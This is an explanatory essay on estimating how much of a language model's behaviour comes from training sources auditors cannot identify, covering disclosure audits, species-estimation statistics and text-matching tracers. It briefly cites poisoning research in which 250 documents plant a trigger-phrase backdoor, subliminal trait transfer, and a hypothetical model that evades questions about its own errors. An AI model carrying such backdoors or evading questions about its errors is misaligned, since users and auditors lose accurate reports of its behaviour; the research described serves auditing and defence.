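# Estimating how much of a model's behaviour comes from training sources nobody has identified

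## Why auditors see only part of a model's training data

A language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, usually a word or part of one. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, they run a very large body of text, the corpus, through the network. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to make the fragment that actually came next slightly more probable. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights further using a smaller, more deliberate selection of good answers to instructions, pairs of answers that human raters have ranked, and problems where a program can check the result. Most of a model's vocabulary and factual content comes from the first stage, and much of its manner from the second. The finished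 weights don't record which texts shaped them, so an auditor, who might be a court's expert, a regulator or an academic researcher, has to work from what the developer publishes and what outsiders can reconstruct.

The auditor first has to choose what unit of training data counts as a source, such as a document, a web domain or a dataset. The number of sources depends heavily on this choice. Meta's published list for Llama 1, reproduced in *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), divides the pretraining corpus into seven datasets: Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (67% of the mixture); C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl (15%); GitHub, Wikipedia and books (4.5% each); scientific preprints (2.5%); and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange (2%). The same corpus has an enormous number of sources if the auditor counts web domains or documents instead.

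The catalogue is the set of sources that the auditor knows of and can search. An unidentified source is one that the developer used in training but that is missing from the catalogue. This includes datasets that the developer names but keeps private, and pages whose presence the auditor cannot confirm. For example, an auditor may know that the developer used Common Crawl but not which of its pages passed the developer's filters. A source that is unidentified to the auditor may still be known to the developer, who may have a complete record of the training data, though this is not certain. When Dodge and colleagues examined C4 in 2021, they found sources they had not expected.

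### What an unidentified source can hide

The most familiar example comes from copyright disputes. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a summary of a lawsuit by book authors, Meta trained versions of Llama on books it downloaded from "shadow libraries", online repositories that offer works for free regardless of copyright. Publishers Weekly names Library Genesis and Anna's Archive among them. The judge sided with Meta in 2025, and the authors asked for leave to appeal in June 2026 (MediaPost, *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training*, 2026). Meta also post-trained its models to stop them from memorising and outputting certain text, so a source can shape a model yet leave few traces in its output.

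Lists that developers hand over in court may also be incomplete. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* covers a hearing at which copyright plaintiffs pointed out that Meta had disclosed only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years. The judge told Meta's counsel that the likelihood of Meta having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". That suspicion is reasonable, but it can't be used to estimate how many issues Meta used.

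Safety auditors want to know where an unwelcome behaviour came from because the remedy depends on it. Suppose a model gives evasive answers when users ask about its own errors, and a search of the catalogued training data finds nothing similar. The cause may be post-training or a pretraining source the auditor hasn't seen, and filtering the known data would not help in either case. An auditor who has read only the post-training records may be missing part of the cause. Islam and Zaman cite an experiment by Minder and colleagues (2026), who changed the pretraining, kept the later post-training identical, and still found effects on behaviour. The method also needed a later step that tied the model to a persona, so the experiment is weak evidence that pretraining fixes a trait by itself.

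Test contamination is the clearest of the three cases. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure what a model can do. If the questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect recall rather than skill. Dodge and colleagues found benchmark material in C4, which made up 15% of Llama 1's training mixture. An auditor can search C4 and discount the affected questions, but nobody outside the developer can do that for a source missing from the catalogue.

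### The state of disclosure in 2026

In an audit dated October 2026, Islam and Zaman examined the documents behind 41 model entries from 17 families, where an entry is one release or a group of variants that share a report. They checked each entry against 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining. The criteria come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score AI companies each year. Entries met an average of 8.90 criteria. The median was 6, and no entry met more than 18.

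The average combines two quite different groups. Fourteen entries came from projects that release training code and data resources along with the model, and scored between 14 and 18. The other 27 offered downloadable weights and little else, and scored between 1 and 10, with a mean of 5.19. As Islam and Zaman acknowledge, part of this gap results from the grouping itself, because releasing code and data puts a project in the first group and also earns it points.

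For cataloguing training data, the individual criteria are more informative than the totals. Of the 41 entries, 37 included the amount of training data. Only three met the criterion for domain composition, which requires the proportions of the corpus that come from sources such as news, code or social media, and all three were in the fully open group. Two met the criterion for language composition. No entry listed an independent outside party with direct access to the data.

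No entry met the criterion for overlap with test data either. The criterion is strict, since a developer has to report overlap for every capability test whose result it publishes. For Llama 3.1, Meta searched for shared runs of eight tokens and published results for its main benchmarks, but it left some tests out, so the entry scored zero. Partial figures like these are still useful to an auditor. For the fully open models, an auditor can often download the data and measure the overlap directly, even if the report omits it.

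Disclosure also does not reliably increase from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of neighbouring releases within ten families. The disclosure score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Across all the pairs, they counted 38 losses, where the later release failed a criterion the earlier one had met, and 28 gains. DeepSeek's first three entries each scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. A loss can mean only that the new report omits a description without saying whether the old one still applies, so it does not show that anyone withdrew a document or hid a practice.

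The Llama family shows disclosure shrinking and then partly recovering.

| Release | Criteria met (of 24) | On acquiring data (of 7) | On processing data (of 3) | What Meta's report gives about origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 10 | 2 | 3 | Seven named sources, each with its share |
| Llama 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | A new mix of publicly available sources |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0 | 3 | Four categories: general knowledge 50%, mathematics and reasoning 25%, code 17%, multilingual text 8% |

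The recovery came from fuller accounts of how Meta cleaned the text and what hardware it used, but the origins of the text stayed vague. An auditor of Llama 1 could gather much the same material and search it, but an auditor of Llama 3.1 learns that 17% of the mixture was code and can't tell from that figure which repositories the code came from.

These figures come from a sample that probably favours better-documented models, because inclusion normally required a technical report from the developer. ChatGPT did the first round of coding, and both authors then checked every decision. The second author worked from the first author's records, so the audit has no independent measure of agreement. A bigger limitation is that all 41 entries have public weights, which excludes the closed models that many people use every day.

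*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 100 indicators that range from training data to social impact. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may have come from rewritten indicators and the addition of new companies, but several developers also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with test data. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve transparency on many of these topics, so much of any improvement would have to come from the disclosure laws that governments have begun to pass.

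### Butterflies, ciphers and marked fish

Auditors will be working with incomplete catalogues for some time, so it would help to know how much is missing. Statisticians have long faced this kind of problem and have developed two families of methods for it.

In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya with a table of how often he had caught each species. He had caught 118 species only once and 74 exactly twice, as Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu recount in *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015). Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring, and Fisher estimated about 75. Fisher published a model for such questions with Corbet and Williams in 1943, and in 1956 I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin found a simple way to make the same kind of prediction.

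Alan Turing had reached a closely related result by another route. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979), Good recalls being Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, when both were breaking German ciphers. Turing worked out how to estimate how common an animal species or a word is in the whole population when it has appeared only a few times in a sample. Good published the idea in 1953 and credited Turing. By then Good had forgotten Turing's simple argument for it, and he supplied his own. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing's argument has never resurfaced.

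All this work is based on the intuition that we can learn about what nobody has found from what has been found only rarely. If a collector has found many species only once, the forest probably holds many more, whereas few are left to find once every species has turned up dozens of times.

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes three quantities people may want to estimate with these methods: the total number of species, the number of new species a return trip of a given length will find, and the probability that the next specimen belongs to a new species. Statisticians call the last one the missing mass. It is the most natural of the three for an audit, where the specimens are a model's outputs and the species are the sources behind them. A count of missing sources would treat them all equally, even though a single textbook might account for far more of what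 a model writes than a thousand obscure websites.

The other family, capture-recapture, uses the overlap between two samples. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist nets some, marks them and puts them back. Once they have mixed with the rest, the biologist nets a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

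Pierre-Simon Laplace used this reasoning in 1802 to estimate the population of France, with newborn babies in place of marked fish. *Introduction to the handbook* (Manly, McDonald and Amstrup, 2005) gives his figures. France registered roughly a million births a year. In a set of communities with reliable mayors, Laplace found 71,866 births a year among 2,037,615 inhabitants, or about 3.5%. If the same rate held across France, the country had about 28.3 million people.

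Biologists usually name the method after the fisheries scientist C. G. J. Petersen, perhaps wrongly. Rivest and Yauck (2023), in *Small Sample Inference for Two-way Capture-Recapture Experiments*, follow an earlier history that credits Petersen with the probability model, in 1889, and credits Dahl, in 1917, and Lincoln, in 1930, with the estimate itself. Goudie and Goudie (2007), in *Who captures the marks for the Petersen estimator?*, examined the fish-marking work of the early twentieth century and found conflicting claims and poor referencing.

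Epidemiologists later applied the method to lists of records instead of netted fish. Rivest and Yauck mention estimates of HIV prevalence and road deaths. A death that appears in both police and hospital files, for example, is equivalent to a fish caught twice. An auditor could try the same with two incomplete lists of a model's sources, perhaps one from court filings and one from passages that the model reproduces word for word. The basic version of the method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a source's chance of being on the other, which is a strong assumption for famous websites and popular books.

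Training data also differs from butterflies in that a search can't show that an output comes from a new source, and neither family of methods was built for this. Corbet could catch a butterfly of a species no one had named and have the specimen in hand. An auditor's search tool compares outputs only with texts already in the catalogue, so it returns "no match" both for an output that comes entirely from an unidentified source and for a sentence that the model put together from thousands of texts, all of which may be in the catalogue. Can counts of how often known sources recur, or the overlap between incomplete lists, still bound the share of a model's behaviour that comes from unidentified sources?

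## Choosing which share to estimate

An auditor who asks how much of a model's behaviour comes from unidentified sources might want the number of those sources, their output share or their causal share. The output share is the fraction of the model's outputs, over a stated set of prompts, that trace to those sources. The causal share is how much a behaviour would change if the developer removed the sources and retrained the model.

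Suppose a developer trains a customer-service model on a million documents, and the auditor's catalogue lacks 200 of them. All 200 are sample dialogues in which an assistant dodges questions about its own errors. Out of 10,000 answers to typical customer questions, 100 closely follow one of these dialogues. When the developer retrains the model without the 200 dialogues, the rate of evasive answers to questions about errors falls from 30% to 6%. The missing documents make up 0.02% of the sources, have an output share of 1% and account for 80% of the evasive answers. If the 200 documents had been recipes, the count would be the same, but the output share and the causal share would probably be close to zero.

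If B(D) is the rate of a behaviour after training on data D, the causal share of a group of sources U is B(D) − B(D without U). In the example, that is 24 percentage points, or 80% after dividing by the original rate of 30%. Either form is fine as long as the auditor says which one is used.

Gaps of this size occur in real models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents, about 0.00016% of the training text, could determine how a 13-billion-parameter model responds whenever a particular phrase appears in the prompt. A less unusual case comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which compares a model trained on ordinary text with one whose developers first filtered out discussion of AI. On one set of test questions, the first model chose the misaligned action (the one its developers would not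 want) 45% of the time, and the filtered model 31%. The removed text therefore had a causal share of 14 percentage points, nearly a third of the original rate. An output share would have been little use here, because a choice between actions contains hardly any wording to trace.

The causal share also depends on the behaviour. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with and without the roughly 8% of documents that contained several terms from a list about sensitive biology. The models trained without those documents knew much less about that area, with no apparent loss elsewhere, so the documents had a large causal share for questions about sensitive biology and almost none for other questions.

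The result of removing sources depends on what replaces them in training. O'Brien's team kept the amount of training constant by training the filtered models on the remaining text for slightly more than one pass. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compared Norwegian models trained with and without copyrighted books and newspapers. Both models also had the same number of training steps, which meant about three passes over the smaller corpus and two over the larger one. The model with the copyrighted text scored 6.73% higher on average. Its corpus also had more foreign-language text, added to keep the balance of languages constant, so the books and newspapers don't account for all of that gain.

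The causal shares of different sources needn't add up to a whole. De la Rosa's team took the model trained without the copyrighted text and trained it further on different subsets of that text in separate runs. Newspapers raised its average score by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, but both together raised it by only 6.52%. Sources can partly replace each other, and the combined run also spent less training time on each. Fiction lowered the score by 1.40%. Some of each gain may come from the extra training itself, which the baseline model didn't get.

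*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports an output and contributive if it caused the model to produce that output. Corroboration doesn't depend on the model, because the same documents would support the same sentence if a different model wrote it. *ContextCite* (2024), which deals with documents in the prompt rather than training data, gives an example of a source that is contributive but not corroborative. A model misreads a fact in a passage and writes something false. The misread passage caused the false statement, but no passage supports it.

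*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that documents can influence a model's prediction of a fact without stating it, but that the influential documents and those stating the fact overlap more as models improve. Text matching may therefore become a better way to find the causes of factual answers. There is less reason to expect this for a tone or a habit, which no single document states.

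### The prompts and the unit of source

An output share is a weighted average over prompts:

output share = Σ w(x) · p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the model's answer to prompt x traces to the group of sources, and w(x) is the weight the auditor gives to that prompt. The weights add up to 1, and the share is undefined until the auditor chooses them.

The choice can change the answer greatly. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested OLMo 3, whose pretraining corpus is public. The study generated 10,000 outputs for each kind of prompt and looked for passages of at least 50 tokens (the units of text a model processes) that also occur in the corpus. Such passages appeared in 41.4% of outputs with no prompt, 8.6% with a single common word as the prompt, and 0.8% with everyday sentences. If half the auditor's prompts were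 empty and half were everyday sentences, the share would be 21.1%. If one prompt in a hundred were empty and the rest were everyday sentences, it would be 1.2%.

Empty prompts are a poor stand-in for real use, and 82% of what OLMo 3 wrote without a prompt looked like code. Ordinary tasks also differ from each other. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of commercial and open chat models with a large snapshot of the web. Explanatory writing overlapped with the snapshot three to ten times as much as creative writing, and the average overlap for encyclopedia-style prompts was above 27%. The auditor also has to fix the tracing rule in advance. When Barmina's team accepted passages of 20 tokens instead of 50, the figure for everyday sentences rose from 0.8% to 8.9%.

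The choice of unit for a source affects the count most, as with Llama 1's corpus. Barmina and colleagues also tested DFM Decoder, a Danish model made by further training an English model on a mixture of the Danish collection Dynaword and the English model's original corpus, Common Pile. Without a prompt, 11% of its outputs contained a long passage from Dynaword and 1.9% contained one from Common Pile. An auditor who had only Common Pile would be missing one source if each dataset counts as a source, or 5.7 million if each document does.

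The unit can also change the output share. Suppose an auditor knows that a developer used Common Crawl but has copies of only some of the pages. If an output comes from one of the other pages, its source is identified when the unit is a dataset but unidentified when the unit is a page.

The estimate also needs a rule for duplicated text, because the long passages that models reproduce often occur dozens of times in the training data, and some copies may be in the catalogue while others are outside it. The simplest rule is to count an output as coming from an unidentified source only if no catalogued source contains the same text. With this rule, adding sources to the catalogue can lower the unidentified share but never raise it.

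### What an unmatched output can mean

Suppose an auditor has settled all this and collects 1,000 outputs. The auditor's search tool, the tracer, finds a match in the catalogue for 620 of them and none for the other 380. The auditor sees only these two totals. In this invented example, the outputs actually come from the following places.

| Tracer's result | Real origin | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Match | A catalogued source | 600 |
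| Match | Somewhere else (a false match) | 20 |
| No match | A catalogued source that the tracer missed | 150 |
| No match | A new composition | 130 |
| No match | An unidentified source | 100 |

A false match is an output that resembles a catalogued text by coincidence. A new composition is an output that draws on so many sources that it can't be traced to any particular one.

At most, all 380 unmatched outputs and all 20 false matches come from unidentified sources, which puts a ceiling of 40% on the output share in this sample of 1,000. Another sample would give slightly different counts, and at this sample size the auditor should allow about three percentage points for chance. The true figure is between 10% and 12%, depending on how many of the false matches come from unidentified sources. The matches can't establish a floor above zero, because the 380 unmatched outputs could all be new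 compositions or come from identified sources that the matching missed.

The auditor doesn't know that there were 20 false matches, but can estimate the false-match rate by running the tracer on matched controls, which are texts that resemble the outputs but cannot have been in the training data. In the example, the tracer falsely matched 20 of the 250 outputs from outside the catalogue, or 8%. If the controls give the same rate, about 92% of all outputs from outside the catalogue should go unmatched. At most 380 / 0.92 = 413 outputs can then have come from outside the catalogue, which raises the ceiling slightly, to 41.3%.

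A ceiling of 40% is more than three times the true figure, and in real models the gap can be much larger. Barmina's team had indexed OLMo 3's pretraining corpus, so missing sources can explain few if any of its unmatched outputs. Yet 91.1% of its outputs to everyday sentences contained no 20-token passage that matched the corpus. An auditor relying on the unmatched rate could not have ruled out that over nine tenths of those outputs came from unidentified sources.

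Looking only at text that the model seems to be reciting doesn't solve this. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) took runs of six tokens in which Pythia, an open model, had given every token a probability of at least 90%. They searched for these runs in the Pile, Pythia's public training corpus, and found exact matches for only 41%. The rate ranged from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs. The model and the search index split text into tokens differently, which may have hidden some matches.

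A tracer that compares meaning instead of wording can recover some of the 150 missed outputs, but it doesn't identify the boundary between copying and composition. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) score an output by how close it is in meaning to the nearest passage in the training data. The score is continuous, so the auditor must choose any cut-off. When SmolLM, a small open model, continued human-written documents, its text was about as close to its training data as human text from outside that data was. Davydov's team warn against using these scores to claim where a text came from.

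The ceiling applies only to the output share, and the causal share can be higher. An unidentified source can make a model more likely to repeat one catalogued text than another, or change the tone of a new composition without supplying any of its words. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an extreme case, first reported by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. They instructed one model to be obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes expressed a preference for cats too, although the numbers never mentioned cats and a tracer would have had nothing to match. As the paper's title suggests, the effect may depend on LoRA, a form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights. It is therefore weak evidence about pretraining, but it does show that the causal share can be large when the output share is zero.

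### Not yet drawn and not in the catalogue

Species estimators may not help narrow the range between 0% and 40%, because they estimate what a sample has missed rather than what the catalogue has missed. A sample can miss sources that are in the catalogue and include sources that are not.

Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, study the missing mass using an urn of coloured balls and prove that its expected value depends almost entirely on how many colours are expected to come up once, twice, three times and so on. As with Corbet's butterflies, anyone can see that a colour is new, even if it has no name. New words are also easy to recognise. In a well-known study described in *The Statistical Compass* (2026), Efron and Thisted treated Shakespeare's known writings as the sample and his words as the species.

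An auditor can label only the outputs whose sources they recognise, and groups the rest together without sorting them by source. An unidentified source may therefore have appeared many times in the sample. For example, of 100 outputs from unidentified sources, 60 might come from a single private dataset. That dataset could be the most common source in the sample, but the auditor has no label for it and so can't count its outputs separately.

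Suppose 31 catalogued sources each account for exactly one of the 620 matches. The simplest species estimator, which goes back to Turing and Good, divides the number of these singletons by the sample size, which gives 31 / 620 = 5%. About 5% of future matches should therefore come from catalogued sources that haven't turned up yet. The estimate would be the same whether none or all of the 380 unmatched outputs came from unidentified sources, because it uses only the 620 matches.

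The hard part of estimating the output share is sorting the 380. If the auditor could tell which 100 outputs came from unidentified sources, dividing 100 by 1,000 would give an unbiased estimate of 10% without extrapolation. On average, that estimate allows for unidentified sources that did not turn up in the sample. Extrapolation would help with other questions, such as how many unidentified sources there are and whether more outputs would keep revealing new ones.

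### Two possible repairs

One option is to sort the unmatched outputs into groups that seem to share an origin and treat each group as a provisional source. Biologists do something similar with bacteria they can't name. One dataset in *Estimating the number of unseen species* consists of 1,221 gene sequences from human skin, which biologists had sorted into 182 groups that stand in for species.

Programs that identify the language of a text have a similar problem with languages they weren't built for. The 2018 survey *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* describes a team that used a clustering program to determine the number of groups, then labelled each group by hand. Other programs return "unknown". That is enough for filtering out unwanted text, where the number of unknown languages doesn't matter, but the auditor would still have the same 380 outputs.

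Grouping assumes that outputs from the same source resemble each other more than outputs from different sources. This is plausible for a passage the model has memorised, but doubtful for a dataset covering many topics. The groups also have to match the unit the auditor uses for the catalogue. Suppose a loose rule puts the 380 outputs into 40 groups, nine of them singletons (groups with one member), while a strict rule makes 250 groups, 190 of them singletons. With the 31 singletons from the catalogue added, the estimated chance that the next output comes from a source not yet seen is 40 / 1,000 = 4% under the loose rule and 221 / 1,000 = 22.1% under the strict one. Both estimates use the same outputs, and the data don't show which rule is right.

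The 150 missed outputs and the 130 new compositions will form groups as well. The auditor can remove some of the missed sources by searching the catalogue again, more thoroughly, for a few members of each group. Among the rest, an unusual passage that appears in answers to unrelated prompts is more likely to be memorised than invented. But models also repeat stock phrases of their own, and an output that occurs only once can't be checked this way. The auditor has to assume that a group that matches nothing comes from a source rather than from a habit of the model.

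The other option is to use a second incomplete list, compiled independently of the catalogue. Suppose a regulator has its own collection of texts that the developer used, and 170 of the 1,000 outputs match it. Of these, 120 also match the catalogue, so the catalogue search found about 71% of the outputs that match the regulator's collection. After the auditor sets aside the 20 false matches, the catalogue search has found 600 outputs. If these are the same proportion of all outputs that have a source, the total is 600 × 170 / 120 = 850, which is 250 more than the catalogue search found.

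This method leaves out new compositions, which shouldn't match either list. But the 250 still combines the 150 catalogue outputs that the tracer missed with the 100 from unidentified sources. To separate them, the auditor needs the tracer's miss rate for catalogued text, which here is 150 out of 750, or 20%. At that rate, 600 true matches imply 750 outputs from the catalogue, so 150 of the 250 were missed matches and the other 100 came from unidentified sources.

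The two lists have to be independent here too, but famous texts are likely to be on both, and the same tracer may miss an output twice if it paraphrases its source. Both effects make the overlap too large and the estimate too low, and the error wouldn't be visible in the figures. If the overlap were 130 instead of 120, the total would be 785 and only 35 outputs would seem to come from unidentified sources.

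Every unidentified source must also have some chance of being on the second list. A private dataset that no outsider has seen has no chance of being on it, so the estimate would leave out that dataset's outputs, even if it were the source of 60 of the 100.

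## Tracing outputs to the sources that are known

Every figure in the example depends on the tracer, so an auditor needs to know how tracers work and how often they go wrong. A tracer can compare outputs with the catalogue by wording or by meaning.

### Exact matching

The simplest tracer looks for passages in an output that also occur word for word in the catalogue. Reading through trillions of words for every output would take far too long, so the program first builds an index called a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end, and a suffix array puts all the suffixes in alphabetical order. If the whole corpus were the sentence "the cat sat on the mat", the list would be:

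1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

Every phrase in the corpus is the beginning of at least one suffix, and suffixes that begin with the same phrase are next to each other in the sorted list. The program can therefore find a phrase by repeatedly checking the middle of the list and discarding the half that can't contain it. Each step halves what is left, so about 42 steps are enough for a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens.

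The list also shows how much of a new sentence matches the listed text. Suppose the model writes "the cat sat down". This falls alphabetically between entries 4 and 5, so the longest match must be at the start of one of those two entries. The longest match is "the cat sat", from entry 5. The program repeats the lookup starting from each word of the output. Starting at "cat" gives "cat sat", which the program discards because it is part of the longer match.

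*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) matches the outputs of an open model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, against its full training data of 3.2 billion documents. Tracing an answer of some 450 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds. The researchers chose matching over influence functions, which estimate how much each training text affected an output, because influence functions need too much computation at this scale.

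Once OLMoTrace has found the longest matches, it keeps only the rarest, which it identifies by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in each match. Three tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus score one in a million, while two tokens that each make up 0.01% score one in 100 million, so the shorter phrase counts as rarer. OLMoTrace keeps one match for every 20 tokens of output, or 23 for an answer of 450 tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match, merges overlapping matches, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and answer.

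A document that matches an answer word for word may still have little to do with it. A language model rated the relevance of the top-ranked documents at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true.

Barmina and colleagues wrote their own version, SimpleTrace, because OLMoTrace's full code was not public. SimpleTrace handles large batches of outputs and was about 19 times faster on OLMo 3's corpus. Unlike OLMoTrace, it lets a match continue past the end of a sentence in the setting the team used, which suits code and lists. It merges overlapping matches only if the combined text occurs in the corpus, whereas OLMoTrace always merges them and so can highlight a passage that no document contains.

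Both programs found the correct longest match in all 19,080 tests. On model outputs, however, both highlighted only 75% of the tokens that at least one of them highlighted. The rule about sentences caused most of the difference. Two auditors using the same catalogue and nominally the same method could therefore get different counts.

To check SimpleTrace for missed matches, the team took 360 passages from documents in three corpora and searched for each one. The program found the exact text every time and the source document in 357 cases. The other three passages each occurred in more than ten documents, and the ten that SimpleTrace retrieved didn't include the original.

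Duplicates like these can also inflate the number of singletons. Suppose 12 outputs contain the same software licence, which appears in 1,000 catalogued documents. If the tracer credits each output to one of those documents at random, there is a 94% chance that it will pick 12 different ones. The auditor would then record 12 singletons, although the model had repeated one text 12 times. To avoid this, the auditor can treat all documents that contain the same passage as one source.

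### What exact matching misses

Changing a few words can make a source harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On passages of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method, HST, on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each new name breaks a long match into short fragments that many documents share.

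Wuhrmann and colleagues found that even text to which Pythia assigned high probability often had no exact match in the training data. In their study, 59% of these low-perplexity spans went unmatched, and changing the model's size or the randomness of its output made little difference. For genetics, 64% to 72% of spans went unmatched, depending on the setting.

The 59% may understate the problem, because the prompts were quotations from the corpus and about a fifth of all the spans were matches that partly repeated the prompt. Excluding those repeats, about 75% of the spans were unmatched. Many of the matched spans were also of little use for tracing. About three quarters of the matched spans about drugs occurred more than 50 times in the corpus, too often to point to a particular source.

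Some unmatched passages may come from near copies in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did this about 152,000 times. The team then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch, which could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages.

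The team searched for near copies of a few of these passages, chosen at random, and found some for every one. In a stricter version, they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a recorded passage. The share of passages the new model could complete fell to about 1%, and much of what it could still complete was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) uses the same design with another model, OLMo-2-1B. Many of the passages this model had memorised were licences and other boilerplate, which tend to circulate in slightly different versions.

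A developer could also hide a source deliberately. Liu and colleagues took a short text too recent to have been in a model's training data and made up to 2,000 copies of it. In each copy, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After a little further training on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original text word for word. An exact search of these copies for any long passage of the original would have found nothing.

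Liu's team concludes that exact overlap is a poor way to define what a model was trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, object that a passage with a near copy in the training data was effectively part of that data, so completing it is ordinary memorisation. Under either definition, an auditor's exact search of the catalogue would find no match even if the near copy were in it. A search that allows for small changes would recover some of these passages but also produce more coincidental matches.

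### Matching by meaning

Davydov and colleagues built a tracer that compares texts by meaning. They cut the training corpora of two small open model families, SmolLM and SmolLM2, into passages of 512 tokens and ran each passage through an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers. These numbers define a direction, and texts with similar meanings have similar directions. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

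For each output, the tracer finds the 100 passages with the highest cosine similarity to it. A slower, more precise program then compares the output with those 100 token by token and keeps the best score. In over 700 cases, this second step moved the passage in second place to first. Passages from near the bottom of the 100 rarely came first, so a wider search would probably have changed little.

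The raw scores are hard to interpret. Even human text that is not in the corpus gets a fairly high score, because people often write similar things, and the scores also vary with length and subject. Davydov's team therefore calibrates them against held-out human text, which comes from the same kind of writing but was not in the training data:

calibrated score = raw score of the output / median raw score of the human text

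A calibrated score of 1 means the output is about as close to the training data as new human writing is, and higher scores mean it is closer.

A high score still doesn't identify a source. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, one SmolLM2 model answered that it isn't harmful, and the answer scored 4.88. When asked how many people were in its family, the same model answered "I have no comment", which scored 4.18. Thousands of documents might contain a sentence like that, and there is no reason to credit any one of them.

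The scores also depend on the human text chosen for comparison. When the team replaced the human answers to one set of questions with other approved answers, the scores changed in scale and two of the models swapped places in the ranking. An auditor using a cut-off of 2, for example, would have counted a different number of matches with each set of answers.

Searching by meaning is also worse than exact matching at telling similar sources apart. An encyclopedia article and a textbook chapter on the same subject might get almost the same score. The search also ranks passages slightly higher when the relevant point comes early. In a test on 9,518 documents, the right passage usually came first, but on average it ranked about one place lower when the relevant sentence was at the end.

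### Telling a match from a coincidence

Both kinds of tracer need a rule for deciding when a match is too close to be a coincidence. Cooper and colleagues base theirs on matched controls. They took 5,000 passages that OLMo 2 32B had been trained on, from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether it continued the passage word for word.

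| Length of ending | Training passages completed | New passages completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.8% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.02% |

The model reproduced 10-token endings from passages it had not been trained on about 24% as often as endings from its training passages. It couldn't have memorised the new endings, so it must have predicted them from the context or from general knowledge. An auditor who tested only the training passages would attribute the whole 7.54% reproduction rate to memory. Many of those completions were probably predictable, but the comparison doesn't show which ones. The problem almost disappears with 50-token endings. The model completed only one of the 5,000 new passages, and that passage turned out to contain older text.

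To judge a single passage, Cooper's team gives it a score, such as the probability that the model assigns to its ending, and compares this with the scores of the controls:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

N is the number of controls. If four of the 5,000 controls score at least as high as the passage, p is 5 / 5,001, or about 0.1%. If none does, p is 1 / 5,001, or 0.02%, which is the smallest value that 5,000 controls allow.

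A new passage chosen in the same way as the controls is equally likely to take any rank among the 5,001, so it will be in the top five about 0.1% of the time. An auditor who accepts only passages with a p-value of 0.1% or less will therefore wrongly accept a new passage at most 0.1% of the time, averaged over possible sets of controls. This limit applies to each passage separately, so an auditor who tests 10,000 new passages should still expect up to ten false matches.

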